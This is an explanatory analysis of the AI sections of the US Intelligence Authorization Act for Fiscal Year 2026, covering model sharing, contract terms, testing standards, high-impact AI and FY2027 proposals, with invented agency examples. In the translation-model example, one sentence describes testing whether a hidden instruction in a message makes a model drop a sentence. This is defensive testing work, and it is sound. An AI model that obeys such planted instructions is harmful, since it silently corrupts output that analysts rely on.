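# AI provisions of the US Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026

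## What the Act is and which of its texts bind the agencies

The Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 is the US law that authorizes intelligence spending from October 2025 to September 2026 and sets rules for the intelligence agencies. It became law on 18 December 2025 as Division F of U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), Public Law 119-60, a much larger act that mainly concerns the armed forces. Four of its sections, 6601 to 6604, explicitly address artificial intelligence. Two more, 6621 and 6623, cover it under broader terms such as "emerging technology".

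Congress uses an authorization act to set ceilings and conditions on spending, and provides the money in separate appropriations acts. For intelligence, most of the ceilings are secret. Congress printed a few in Division F, such as $678,853,000 for the Director of National Intelligence's management account, and left the rest to a classified schedule. The Director's request for the National Intelligence Program, the budget for intelligence of national rather than purely military use, is public. It was $81.9 billion, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's report on the Senate version of the bill, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The rest of the Act is policy, ranging from a new trespass offence for intelligence property to rules on buying synthetic DNA.

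"Intelligence community" is a legal category. The National Security Act of 1947 lists the members, and US statutes call each one an element. The House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the equivalent report on the House version, reprints the list:

- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA);
- four defense agencies: the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office;
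- the intelligence arms of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and Coast Guard;
- the intelligence arms of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Department of Energy;
- offices in the Departments of State, the Treasury and Homeland Security.

The intelligence community has eighteen named bodies, nine of them in the Department of Defense, and the president may designate others. The Director of National Intelligence heads the community and sets its common policies.

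The AI sections assign tasks to several officials. Under section 6601, the director of the NSA must write guidance on protecting AI from theft by foreign governments. Section 6602 covers sharing and buying AI, including model weights, the learned numbers that allow anyone who has them to run a trained model. Section 6603 covers testing and the use of publicly available models inside classified computer environments. A model counts as publicly available if the general public can use it, even if its weights can't be downloaded. Under section 6604, the Director must develop standards for removing the Chinese application DeepSeek from national security systems, which 44 U.S.C. 3552 defines as government information systems used for intelligence, military and similar work. Under section 6621, six agency heads must measure how well their agencies adopt new technology. Several tasks are assigned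 to Chief Artificial Intelligence Officers, who have lead responsibility for AI in an element or, in one case, in the whole community.

The defense act also covers AI outside Division F. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists a separate group of sections for the Department of Defense, including a security policy for the department's AI systems (section 1512) and its own ban on DeepSeek (section 1532). The nine defense elements have to consult both these sections and Division F.

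### Two committee bills and one negotiated text

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence approved its bill, S. 2342, on 15 July 2025 by 15 votes to 2, with Senators Wyden and Heinrich against. (The printed roll call lists sixteen names in favour because it includes a Senator Casey who appears in none of the committee's other recorded votes that day.) The AI sections were added as amendments, five from Vice Chairman Warner and one, on critical technologies, from Senator Young. The committee adopted all six in a single voice vote, along with some thirty amendments on other subjects. It recorded no dispute over AI, and Wyden's written dissent is about Senate confirmation of agency lawyers, unexplained firings and the independence of inspectors general.

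The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence took up its bill, H.R. 5167, on 10 September 2025. The committee rejected seven Democratic amendments by 12 votes to 14 but then reported the bill by unanimous consent. In its announcement, the House Intelligence Committee (2025) listed faster use of AI and better security for AI systems among the bill's aims. Its formal report followed on 28 November.

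The two bills differed in emphasis. Warner's amendments mostly put conditions on how the agencies use AI, with procurement rules, performance tracking and special requirements for "high-impact" systems. The House committee wanted quicker approvals and the greatest practicable use of classified data for training models, and it asked the NSA for a detailed plan against theft.

The two committees negotiated a common text, and Congress passed it as part of the defense act instead of enacting either bill separately. The defense act became law twenty days after the date of the House report. Congress likely chose this route because it passes a defense act every year, half of the named elements belong to the Department of Defense, and it had passed the intelligence acts for fiscal years 2023, 2024 and 2025 the same way.

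| Subject | Senate bill | House bill | Enacted text | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting AI from theft | 607 | 411 | 6601 | House plan kept in shorter form; Senate's required research test-bed dropped |
| Developing, buying and sharing AI | 608 | none | 6602 | Kept |
| High-impact AI systems | 609 | none | none | Dropped |
| Publicly available models | 610 | none | 6603 | Kept, for models hosted in classified environments |
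| Guidance on foundation models | 611 | none | none | Dropped; a non-binding passage on training data covers related ground |
| Strategy on critical technologies | 612 | none | 6623 | Kept |
| Removal of DeepSeek | none | 405 | 6604 | Kept, but no longer as an amendment to the 1947 Act |
| Training models on classified data | none | 408 | none | Dropped |
| Faster review of AI systems | none | 409 | none | Dropped |
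| Metrics for technology adoption | none | 410 | 6621 | Kept; the text no longer names AI |

### What force each text has

Division F has the most authority because it is the only text that both chambers passed and that became law. Where it uses "shall", the official concerned has a legal duty. The classified schedule of amounts has the same authority because section 6102 makes its figures the authorized amounts.

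The Senate and House Intelligence Committees' joint *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* ranks below the statute. It explains the final text and gives the agencies further instructions. When the House and Senate pass different versions of a bill, a conference committee with members from both can settle the text and issue a joint statement explaining it. This statement came from negotiations between the two intelligence committees instead, so Congress provided in section 6003 that, for carrying out Division F, it has the same effect "as if it were a joint explanatory statement of a committee of conference". It is therefore strong evidence of how to read and apply the Act but, like a conference statement, is not law.

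The statement's wording also varies in strength. On section 6602, the committees "direct" the community's Chief Information Officer to consult defense officials when looking for AI systems that several agencies could use. On performance tracking, they write only that they "are of the view" that it should include certain steps. A still weaker passage gives the "sense of the Committees" that agencies should seek to evaluate a model's training data and, as far as practicable, avoid public models found to contain unlawfully obtained information on US persons. A "sense" is an opinion, so an agency that ignores it is not disobeying an order, though it may have to explain itself to the committees that authorize its budget.

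The committee reports get their force from the statement, in which the Senate and House Intelligence Committees incorporate "all direction contained in" both reports and tell the executive branch to comply with it. This adds very little on AI, because neither report has an AI direction outside the bill text and the section summaries. The Senate committee's other directions cover Chinese development finance, cryptocurrency mines, TikTok and narcotics money, among other things. The House committee asks for briefings and assessments on subjects such as Iranian oil sales, Hong Kong and staffing at the State Department's intelligence bureau. The most useful item for anyone following AI is the House committee's general expectation that agencies answer members' follow-up questions within 60 days, barring reasonable extenuating circumstances, since a member could ask about AI.

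The section summaries are a harder case, because both reports summarize sections that the negotiators later dropped. House section 409, for example, would have given the Director 90 days to issue guidance on speeding up reviews of AI systems and required element heads to notify Congress of any review that ran past 60 days. If "all direction" includes the summaries, both duties apply even though Congress left section 409 out of the Act. That reading has some support, because the committees did not define "direction" and the summary of section 409 contains the word "directs".

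The better reading is that the summary binds nobody. It describes what a bill would do once enacted, and both committees put their orders elsewhere in the reports, in sentences that use the phrase "the Committee directs". Treating the summaries as binding would also produce orders that no one could follow. The Senate bill would have moved the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to the FBI, while the House bill would have turned it into a National Counterintelligence Center within the office of the Director of National Intelligence. Each report summarizes its own committee's plan, and the executive branch cannot carry out both. Finally, when the committees wanted to keep the substance of a dropped section, they wrote it into the explanatory statement as a new direction. They did this for Senate sections on counterintelligence support at the Treasury and on drones near the borders,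 but not for section 409 or the Senate's section 609 on high-impact AI.

The classified annex is hard to place in this order because it contains both the schedule, which is law, and a detailed account of what the committees intended. It also replaces the classified directions that accompanied the two earlier reports, at least for programs and activities that the schedule authorizes. The House Intelligence Committee had told elements to "strictly comply" with its own annex, so the committees plainly expect elements to obey this kind of text. The public cannot know whether any of the annex concerns AI, so the absence of a public duty on a given point does not show that the agencies have none.

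A text's legal rank is also a poor guide to whether agencies comply with it. In the Act for fiscal year 2025, Congress required the Director and the Secretary of Defense to set up a working group on the lessons of the war in Ukraine. The Senate and House Intelligence Committees complain in the statement that the group did not exist and that the agencies had been unresponsive to repeated inquiries. The committees responded with a new direction, which ranks below the statute, and set a 30-day deadline.

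### The 2023 provision behind sections 6602 and 6603

Parts of the AI text amend section 6702 of the intelligence act for fiscal year 2023, which is now 50 U.S.C. 3334m, and are hard to understand without it. Subsections (a) and (b) of section 6702 place the Director in charge of AI policies for the intelligence community. Subsection (c) provided for a designated lead official on AI in each element.

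Congress changed that provision in two steps. Section 6602(a) makes the element leads Chief Artificial Intelligence Officers. Section 6603 then adds a new subsection (c), which extends the Director's policies "to the greatest extent possible" to publicly available models in classified environments, and a new subsection (d) on testing standards. The old subsection (c), which covers the officers, becomes subsection (e), so documents from before December 2025 that cite section 6702(c) for the element leads are now out of date on that point.

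These edits have no expiry date, so they do not lapse when the fiscal year ends. The rest of section 6602, which covers re-use, sharing, contract terms and performance tracking, is not part of section 6702, so readers have to look for it in Division F. Section 6601 amends a different law, section 6504 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025.

### Section 6623 and foreign technology

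Section 6623 began as Senator Young's amendment. It gave the Director 60 days from enactment, until 16 February 2026, to develop a strategy for intelligence on "critical and emerging technologies". The strategy covers coordination among the elements as they collect, analyse and circulate foreign intelligence on these technologies, and the sharing of that intelligence with departments responsible for matters such as regulation, research, public health and export controls. The Director then had 30 days to send a copy to the intelligence, appropriations and homeland security committees. The section does not require publication.

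The section is only partly about AI. Its text does not mention AI or define the technologies it covers. AI would normally count as one of them, but a strategy that dealt mainly with semiconductors or biotechnology could satisfy the section. It also concerns what the agencies learn about technology abroad, while sections 6602 and 6603 govern the AI that the agencies use themselves.

### The bills for fiscal year 2027

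As of December 2026, the last documented step for both successor bills is committee approval. The Senate Intelligence Committee published its report on the Senate bill, *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on 5 August. The House committee has approved its own version, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. Committee approval does not change any agency's duties, so the 2025 text remains the one to consult.

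Both intelligence committees want to build on the 2025 Act. The Senate committee would extend section 6604 from DeepSeek to any product or service of Chinese entities on three US government lists. It would also restore the research test-bed at the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, which negotiators dropped in 2025, and add a review of how the agencies use AI in choosing targets for lethal force. The House bill would establish a chief AI officer to coordinate strategy across the intelligence community, according to ExecutiveGov. The 2025 Act already assigns work to a chief AI officer, but none of its AI sections creates the post.

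## Adopting, buying and reusing AI across agencies

Intelligence agencies often need the same kinds of AI, such as software that translates documents or picks out vehicles in images. Section 6602 is meant to get them to reuse more of what they already have and buy the rest on better terms. The intelligence community's Chief Information Officer, who oversees its shared computer systems, identifies AI that several of the community's elements could use. Each element's Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer adopts policies to promote sharing it, and the Chief Information Officer supplies model terms for new contracts. Congress set only one deadline, 18 December 2026, for identifying the systems.

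Readers can find the section on its own in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws. The short summary there is slightly wrong, because it gives the Chief Information Officer the job of promoting the sharing of AI "data and systems". The Act gives that job to the elements' AI officers, and its text mentions code, models and weights but not data.

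### From AI officer to sharing policy

Section 6602(a) changes little in practice, because it mainly gives the existing AI leads a new title. Congress set no deadline for filling the post and did not ask to be notified of who holds it. Congress was stricter about biotechnology. Section 6611 of the enacted text, posted in full by the Senate Intelligence Committee, gave the heads of six elements 90 days to designate a senior official for biotechnology and then 15 days to notify Congress.

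Under section 6602(b), the Chief Information Officer must identify "commonly used" AI systems or functions that have the greatest potential for reuse "without significant modification", and must involve the intelligence community's own Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer. The Senate bill lacked the words about modification, so it would also have let the Chief Information Officer pick systems that needed a lot of adapting. The choice between "systems" and "functions" could greatly affect how much is covered. Identifying one program covers that program, while identifying object detection as a function might cover every element's object-detection models.

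In the explanatory statement, the Senate and House Intelligence Committees added an instruction to consult defense officials for any system that a defense element uses. The Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security chooses these officials. Consulting them is a sensible precaution, since the Department of Defense may have its own plans for replacing or restricting these systems.

Section 6602(c) requires each element's AI officer to adopt a policy to promote sharing, "to the extent practical", with other elements that rely on common AI systems or functions. The policy covers custom-developed code and "other key technical components", including models and weights, whether the agency built or bought them. Elements must have a policy, but the section does not require them to share. The policy need only cover systems and functions that the Chief Information Officer has identified,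 so an agency may share a useful model that is missing from the list, but section 6602 does not require a policy on it. The policies have no deadline, so an element could wait for the list in December 2026 and still have no policy well into 2027.

The Act leaves some doubt about whether the policies must cover commercial models. If "custom-developed" describes the components as well as the code, the policies need not cover standard commercial products. The Senate bill supported this reading because it treated models and weights as kinds of custom-developed code. The enacted text puts them in a broader group, so it can also be read to include standard products.

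### An invented example: one ship detector, two agencies

In a hypothetical case, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has an object-detection model that finds ships in satellite images. Coast Guard Intelligence wants a copy of the weights to run the model on its own computers.

The sharing policy applies only if the Chief Information Officer has identified either the model or the function of ship detection. If the Coast Guard's pictures come from aircraft instead of satellites, engineers might have to retrain the model, which might then not qualify as reusable "without significant modification". The geospatial agency is also part of the Department of Defense, so the Chief Information Officer would have to coordinate with defense officials before deciding.

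If the model makes the list, the geospatial agency's AI officer must have a policy that promotes sharing it as far as is consistent with protecting intelligence sources and methods. If the agency trained the model on secret satellite images, someone who tested it carefully might learn how small a ship the satellites can make out. The agency could keep the weights to itself and offer a version trained on commercial images. It could also let the Coast Guard submit pictures and get results back without holding the model.

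"To the extent practical" gives the agency more discretion. For example, the Coast Guard might lack suitable chips on its classified network, or the geospatial agency might lack the staff to support a second user. Congress did not define "practical" or name anyone to settle a disagreement. The Coast Guard could complain to the Director of National Intelligence, but it could not demand the weights under section 6602.

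That leaves the contract. If government employees built the model from scratch, there is probably no vendor to ask. If a company built it, the answer depends on what the geospatial agency bought:

- **Rights for the whole government.** The contract lets any federal agency use the weights, so the Coast Guard can have a copy.
- **Rights for one agency.** The contract limits use to the geospatial agency, so the Coast Guard needs the company's permission and may have to pay for it.
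- **Access only.** The model runs on the company's servers and the geospatial agency never receives the weights. It has nothing to copy, and the Coast Guard needs a contract of its own.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would have applied the sharing policies "except as explicitly prohibited by a contractual obligation". Negotiators removed those words, but agencies are still bound by their contracts. Section 6602 does not override existing licenses, and a transfer that breaches one is hardly practical. The change probably matters more where a contract is unclear. Under the Senate wording, a contract would have excused an agency from sharing only if it explicitly banned it. An agency can now argue that legal doubt alone makes sharing impractical.

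### Contract terms and the April 2025 memorandum

An agency can avoid most of these problems by buying the right to share at the start. Section 6602(d) therefore requires the Chief Information Officer to give the elements model contract terms. The terms must address rights in technical data and AI datasets, reduce dependence on proprietary information, and encourage competition, including by favoring interoperable products, which work with other vendors' systems. The heads of the elements only have to consider these terms. Congress set no deadline for them, and they would not change contracts already in force.

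The Senate Intelligence Committee had wanted the Act to go further. Its *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) describes section 608 as a way to apply the White House budget office's purchasing rules of 3 April 2025 to the intelligence community. Russell Vought, the office's director, issued those rules in memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). The memorandum exempts every element of the intelligence community, along with AI that any agency buys as a component of a national security system.

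The exemption for intelligence elements depends on who is buying, so it covers even the CIA's ordinary office software. At the FBI, it covers only the intelligence elements. For agencies that must comply, the rules apply to contracts put out for bids on or after 30 September 2025, and to later renewals of older contracts.

| Subject | April 2025 memorandum | Senate section 608 | Enacted section 6602 |
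|---|---|---|---|
| Does it apply to intelligence elements? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vendors training on agency data | Agencies should ensure that contracts permanently bar training public or commercial AI on non-public inputs and outputs without explicit consent | Contracts must protect data from use in training or improving commercial products without the element head's express permission | No required term |
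| Ownership and data rights | Contracts must clearly divide ownership and intellectual property rights | Elements must take steps to keep sufficient rights to federal data and to improvements in it | Model terms, for consideration |
| Dependence on one vendor | Agencies should set the scope of licenses to avoid "vendor lock-in" | Model terms to prevent "vendor lock-in", for consideration | Model terms to "minimize dependency on proprietary information", for consideration |

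Lock-in occurs when switching costs so much that an agency has to stay with its current vendor. The law firm Nelson Mullins' *Trump Administration Issues Guidance on Use Deployment and Procurement of AI* lists some of the memorandum's remedies, such as requiring the vendor to pass on its knowledge and letting the agency move its data and models elsewhere. Vought also told agencies to make sure they keep access to the components they need to run and monitor a system for as long as necessary. A contract clause guaranteeing this access would help the geospatial agency in the invented example keep its ship detector running, but would not by itself give the Coast Guard any rights.

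The memorandum also favors American suppliers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) tells agencies to maximize their use of American AI. Neither Senate section 608 nor section 6602 has such a preference.

The most important term that negotiators dropped is the one on training. Agencies hold sensitive material that is not classified, and even the questions that analysts type into a commercial service could reveal what they are working on. The Senate version would have let an element head give permission, so agencies would have kept most of their flexibility. The case for leaving the term out is that few companies make the most capable models, so an element may get a better deal if it can negotiate every term. Rules on classified information also stop a vendor from putting secret data into a public product. Elements may have internal rules with the same effect as the dropped term, but section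 6602 does not require any.

The Senate bill would also have required element heads to consider limits on how vendors reuse information derived from government data in products they sell to foreign governments. Negotiators dropped this requirement too.

### Measuring adoption under section 6621

Section 6621 concerns how well six agencies adopt new technology in general: the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, the NSA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office and the Defense Intelligence Agency. By 14 September 2026, each had to develop and implement a process for assessing its success with "the most relevant emerging technologies", covering adoption, integration and operational impact. By 18 December 2026, each agency head must brief the intelligence and appropriations committees of both chambers on the metrics, the agency's success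 in meeting them, and any changes in law or regulation that would help.

Each agency uses one set of metrics and reports results for the agency as a whole. The agencies' processes may differ, and Congress asked nobody to write common metrics, so the committees may be unable to compare the CIA's results with the NSA's. An agency-wide figure could also hide a single system that works badly.

The section began as section 410 of the House bill, which is on the U.S. Congress website. The deadlines were the same, but the House text named AI as one of the technologies and required the agencies to measure three things:

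- safety and security
- effectiveness and efficiency
- the effect of a technology on the risk to a mission or its chance of success

Negotiators removed both the reference to AI and the list. Removing the reference probably makes little difference, because an agency could hardly leave AI out of its "most relevant" technologies in 2026. Removing the list matters more. "Operational impact" still covers much of what the House meant by effectiveness and mission risk, but nothing in the enacted text clearly requires a measure of safety. An agency could report success by counting how many employees used a chatbot and how much time they saved, even if the chatbot often leaked information between projects. Negotiators did improve oversight by adding the appropriations committees, which control funding, to the briefings.

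### Two House proposals that negotiators dropped

**Training on classified data (section 408).** Negotiators dropped this section, which would have given the president 180 days to issue or update policies for the whole intelligence community on using classified information to train or refine AI models. The policies were to maximize the amount of usable data "to the greatest extent practicable", including data at the most sensitive levels, while protecting it from unauthorized use and obeying existing law. Without the section, the Act neither requires nor forbids such training, and each element's existing rules continue to apply.

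The argument for section 408 is that training a model on public text gives it little information about the agencies' own subjects and sources. Separate rules in each element also make it hard to train one model on several agencies' data, even when all of them would benefit.

The argument against section 408 is that it could have exposed secrets. Agencies limit each document to people who need to know its contents, but a model combines what it learns from many documents and can sometimes repeat passages from them. An analyst might get an answer that draws on a file they have no right to see, and a thief who copied the model's weights might get something from every file used to train it. Section 408 would also have worked against section 6602, since a model trained on the most sensitive data is the hardest to share. Common rules would be useful, but agencies could have them without being told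 to use as much secret data as possible.

**Faster approval (section 409).** Before an agency runs new software on its networks, an official has to accept the security risk and issue an authorization to operate. The House committee wanted to speed up these reviews for AI. If a review took more than 60 days, the head of the element would have had seven days to notify the intelligence committees. The notice requirement would have ended after five years.

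Supporters of section 409 could point out that companies replace their models within months, so a model may be outdated by the time a slow review ends. A reviewer could also have taken longer than 60 days, and the only consequence would have been a letter to Congress. Even so, a reporting deadline puts pressure on reviewers. To avoid the letter, some might approve a system just before the deadline or reject one that needed only a few more tests. A system with access to many secret databases may well need more than two months of checking.

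The notices still seem worthwhile because they would have shown the committees where approvals were delayed. Congress could have chosen a longer period if 60 days produced too many notices. The metrics under section 6621 might show slow adoption, but agencies do not have to report how long their reviews take. Section 6602 does not address whether an agency that receives a shared model may rely on the first agency's approval. In the invented example, the Coast Guard could get the weights and then wait months for permission to run them.

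### Signs of implementation and the bills for 2027

Congress did not require anyone to publish the names of the AI officers, the list of reusable systems, the sharing policies, the model contract terms or the adoption metrics, so the agencies could do all of this work out of public view. In its July 2025 bill, the Senate committee assigned a task to the "Intelligence Community Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer Council" as if the council already existed, which is indirect evidence that the officers were in place before the Act.

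Section 703 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would also have these officers study whether the agencies should label intelligence that AI has produced or substantially altered. The officers would also set up a process for tracking security incidents that affect AI systems. The section would not change the rules on reuse, sharing and contracts in section 6602, or the metrics in section 6621.

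The bill would add rules for AI agents, which it defines as systems that choose their own actions and can carry them out directly. The Director would have a year to review whether the intelligence community's systems for controlling access to information can handle agents. Until the review was complete, the Director could not let outside departments use the community's information in their agents.

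The Director would then issue guidance on agents and consider several further controls while preparing it. One would require an element that used another element's information in an agent to document what the agent could access and its purpose. The Coast Guard might have to provide this documentation if it built the ship detector into an agent that fetched the geospatial agency's images on its own. Another control would favor open technical standards that several model providers support, extending the preference for interoperable products in section 6602(d) to agents.

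The House committee's bill for 2027 would significantly increase funding for access to the most advanced models for intelligence collection and cyber operations, ExecutiveGov reports. The bill's plan for a community-wide chief AI officer could also affect section 6602, under which the Chief Information Officer currently leads the search for reusable systems and the community's AI officer only helps. Creating the post in law could change these roles, depending on the powers that come with it.

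## Testing models before and after they are put to use

Agencies that share a model are all exposed to its faults. The Act addresses testing in section 6603, which mainly concerns checks before an agency adopts a model, and section 6602(e), which requires agencies to keep checking the AI they already use. The enacted text, as posted by the Senate Intelligence Committee, sets no deadline for either and requires no report to Congress on the results.

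### Public models in classified environments

Section 6603 requires the Director of National Intelligence to ensure that the intelligence community's AI policies apply "to the greatest extent possible" to publicly available models hosted in classified environments. These are computer systems or networks allowed to hold secret information. The Senate Intelligence Committee wrote in its report on the Senate version that it wanted public models to get the same oversight as commercial ones. Without the rule, an office might treat a freely downloaded model as ordinary software and not apply the AI policies.

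The wording allows for cases where a policy can't be applied. For example, a policy may require a vendor to answer questions about its product, which is impossible if the model's makers have disbanded. The duty is still stricter than the duty to promote sharing in section 6602(c), which applies only "to the extent practical".

The enacted rule covers more models than the Senate's version, section 610, although that section's heading sounds broader because it refers to models "used for intelligence purposes". Under the bill text from the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025), a model had to serve an intelligence purpose, such as collection or analysis, and also be in a classified environment. Negotiators dropped the first condition, so the enacted rule also covers, for example, a public model that a personnel office runs on a classified network to sort job applications. They also removed an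 instruction to revise Intelligence Community Directive 505, the community's directive on AI, and left the Director to decide which policies need changes.

### Standards for testing

The intelligence community's Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer, or another officer whom the Director designates, must set standards for testing AI models "in proportion to risk". The standards must include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring method. They must also cover nine qualities, which Congress did not define: performance, efficacy, safety, fairness, transparency, accountability, appropriateness, lawfulness and trustworthiness.

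The standards must apply across common uses of AI. The Act's examples are machine translation, object detection (finding things in an image) and object recognition (working out what they are). The Senate bill also listed targeting. Because the Act's list is not exhaustive, the officer can still write standards for targeting but does not have to.

The subsection of section 6603 on standards refers to "artificial intelligence models", so it covers models that agencies build themselves or commission from a contractor as well as widely available models such as ChatGPT. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice describes these more narrowly as standards for widely available models, and the section's heading supports that reading.

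The Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer must also work with the officers in each element to set standards for a secure computing environment where elements can test models before acquiring them. The officers can choose one or more levels of classification for the environment. Tests on unclassified computers can't use the classified material that the model will process once it is in use. The Senate bill would have required the officers to identify a suitable environment. The enacted text requires only standards, so an element may have to find or build its own environment.

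Section 6603 does not require any element to test a model before buying it, though an element that skips the test may be breaking its own rules or the Director's policies.

### The two limits in section 6603(b)

The first limit is that nothing in the new rules on public models and testing authorizes an intelligence official to direct a vendor to alter a model "to favor a particular viewpoint". For instance, an official could not cite a fairness standard to make a company's chatbot take one side in a border dispute.

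Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, calls this limit strange and links it to a July 2025 executive order against "woke AI". The order required agencies to withhold contracts from companies whose models do not meet its definitions of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", with exceptions for national security. Toh doubts that an agency would break the rule by telling vendors to test for bias and correct it, because doing so can make a model's summaries of disputed subjects more accurate.

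The limit is also narrower than a ban, because it prevents officials from reading a new power into section 6603 but leaves their powers under other laws unchanged. It does not stop an agency from rejecting a model because of its answers and buying a different one.

The second limit is that the new rules apply only to the intelligence community. Most of its elements belong to larger departments, so the rules cover the Army's intelligence arm but not its combat units, and the FBI's intelligence elements but not the rest of the bureau. If an intelligence office and a non-intelligence office in the same department use the same model, only the intelligence office has to follow standards set under section 6603.

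### Checking models after adoption

Section 6602(e) requires the head of each element to "track and evaluate performance" of the AI that the element has procured or developed. That performance includes the other eight qualities listed in section 6603. Congress did not specify how often elements must evaluate their AI or what they must do about a bad result.

The two intelligence committees give more detail in their explanatory statement, published online as the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*. In their view, tracking should at least include:

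- documenting the origin of the data used to train, fine-tune or operate the system, if the information is readily available, for example in a model card (a developer's description of its model);
- continuing to test the system, the vendor's products and the measures for managing risk, including under real-world conditions;
- setting conditions for retraining or retiring the system;
- monitoring after the contract award whether the system achieves its documented mission outcomes, where this suits the product.

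Section 608(e) of the Senate bill would have made seven practices legally binding. Versions of four remain in the statement but lack the force of law. The other three were recording a system's known capabilities and limits, considering contract terms that favor continuous improvement, and checking for overfitting to test data.

The last of these is probably the most serious loss. A model overfits a test when it has learned the particular test questions and can't do as well on new ones. This is a risk with public models because their training data may include published benchmarks. A model could get an excellent score and still perform poorly on an agency's own documents. The Senate's list also omitted fairness and lawfulness. The negotiated law sets more goals than the Senate's version but gives less instruction on how to reach them.

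### An invented example: a downloadable translation model

In a hypothetical case, the State Department's intelligence bureau downloads the weights of a public translation model and installs them on a classified network to translate intercepted messages in Persian.

The model is generally available and is in a classified environment, so the Director must extend the community's AI policies to it as far as possible. The testing standards should also cover it, because translation is one of the three named uses. If the bureau wanted the model only to skim foreign newspapers, "in proportion to risk" would justify a lighter test than for translating messages about a possible attack.

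The officer who writes the standards has to turn the nine qualities into tests. For performance, the bureau could compare the model's output with trusted human translations. Efficacy might mean analysts find important messages sooner without missing more of them. A safety test could check whether a hidden instruction in a message makes the model leave out a sentence. For fairness, the bureau could compare error rates between dialects, since a good average may hide poor results for one group of speakers. Toh warns that models' poor handling of context, particularly in languages other than English, could lead agencies to identify the wrong people as threats and overlook real threats.

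After installation, the bureau's head must track the model's performance if the bureau "procured" or developed it. A model downloaded for free might not meet either condition, since "procured" usually suggests a purchase. The committees seem to have distinguished procurement from use and adoption, because their passage on training data refers separately to "use, procurement, or adoption". The duty clearly applies if a contractor supplies the model under a contract, and probably applies if the bureau retrains it on its own data. The safest course is to track every model, because free models can make equally serious translation errors.

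The four practices from the explanatory statement remain recommendations. The bureau could keep the model card, have linguists check a sample of translations every month, and decide in advance what error rate would lead it to retire the model. The practice of monitoring after a contract award is hard to apply here because a free download has no contract.

Some of this changes if the bureau's staff use the model through a public website instead:

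| Subject | Model on the classified network | Model on the open internet |
|---|---|---|
| Community AI policies | The Director must extend them to the model as far as possible | Section 6603 does not require this, though the policies may already cover such use |
| Testing standards | Cover translation models | Cover translation models |
| Tracking performance | Required if the bureau procured or developed the model | Required if the bureau pays for the service; doubtful for a free account |
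| Four tracking practices | Recommended | Recommended, but harder to follow |
| Evaluating training data | Recommended | Recommended |

Staff could not lawfully type the secret messages into the website, so they would use it for public documents. That lowers the risk, which is a reasonable argument for the narrower rule. But the company can change an online model at any time, so earlier test results may not apply to the current version, while a downloaded model stays the same until the bureau replaces it.

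### The high-impact category

Some uses of AI can cost people their freedom or their lives. The Senate bill would have applied stricter rules to these "high-impact" uses, but the enacted text does not contain the term. Under section 609, each element would have had to keep an inventory of its high-impact uses and send it to the intelligence committees every year. The Director would have set minimum standards for:

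- continuous monitoring, and independent testing by people who had not developed or bought the system;
- an account of the system's risks, benefits and legal safeguards before deployment;
- comparison of its costs with those of human-led alternatives;
- human oversight, staff training and protection for whistleblowers.

The Senate committee gave the Director 30 days to issue guidance on interpreting the term "high-impact AI" and did not write its own definition. Its report linked section 609 to two executive branch policies.

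The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, on the use of AI, on 3 April 2025 alongside its purchasing rules. It classes AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it and provide human oversight. The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems, so it does not apply to the translation model on the classified network.

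The second policy, National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), was meant for such systems. President Biden issued it in October 2024, with a framework that applied a similar test to national security work. One example of a high-impact use was classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. According to Toh, the guidance required agencies to weigh costs against benefits, look for unlawful discrimination and ways the system could fail, and get an independent evaluation. It also gave them sweeping discretion to waive these safeguards.

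President Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), whose recipients include the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the CIA. The new memorandum calls for updated policies on managing, acquiring and using AI, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Any special treatment of high-impact AI in the intelligence community now depends mainly on these policies and each element's own rules.

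Section 610 of the Senate bill would have gone further than either definition in one respect, by requiring higher performance standards for any AI task whose output could "directly or indirectly" serve as an input for a lethal application. If an analyst used the invented translation model to find out where a target was staying, the Senate rule would have covered that use. Under a "principal basis" test, the bureau could argue that the translation was only one of many pieces of evidence. The enacted phrase "in proportion to risk" allows the Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer to set an equally strict standard or to decide that a general translation test is enough.

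### Training data and the meaning of "collection"

Intelligence agencies have special rules for collecting information about Americans. These rules create a problem when an agency wants to inspect a model's training data, which may contain millions of names, photographs and private messages. If inspecting the data counts as collecting it, the agency may need a legal basis to look and then have to limit what it keeps. A cautious lawyer might advise against looking, and the agency would then know less about the model it was buying.

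Section 611 of the Senate bill stated, in a non-binding "sense of Congress", that evaluating a model's training data, labeling methods and weights does not constitute collection. The committee's report instead summarized the section as meaning that such an evaluation should not determine whether using the model counts as collection. Under the bill's wording, an agency might be free to inspect the data but still be unsure whether it is collecting information when it uses the model.

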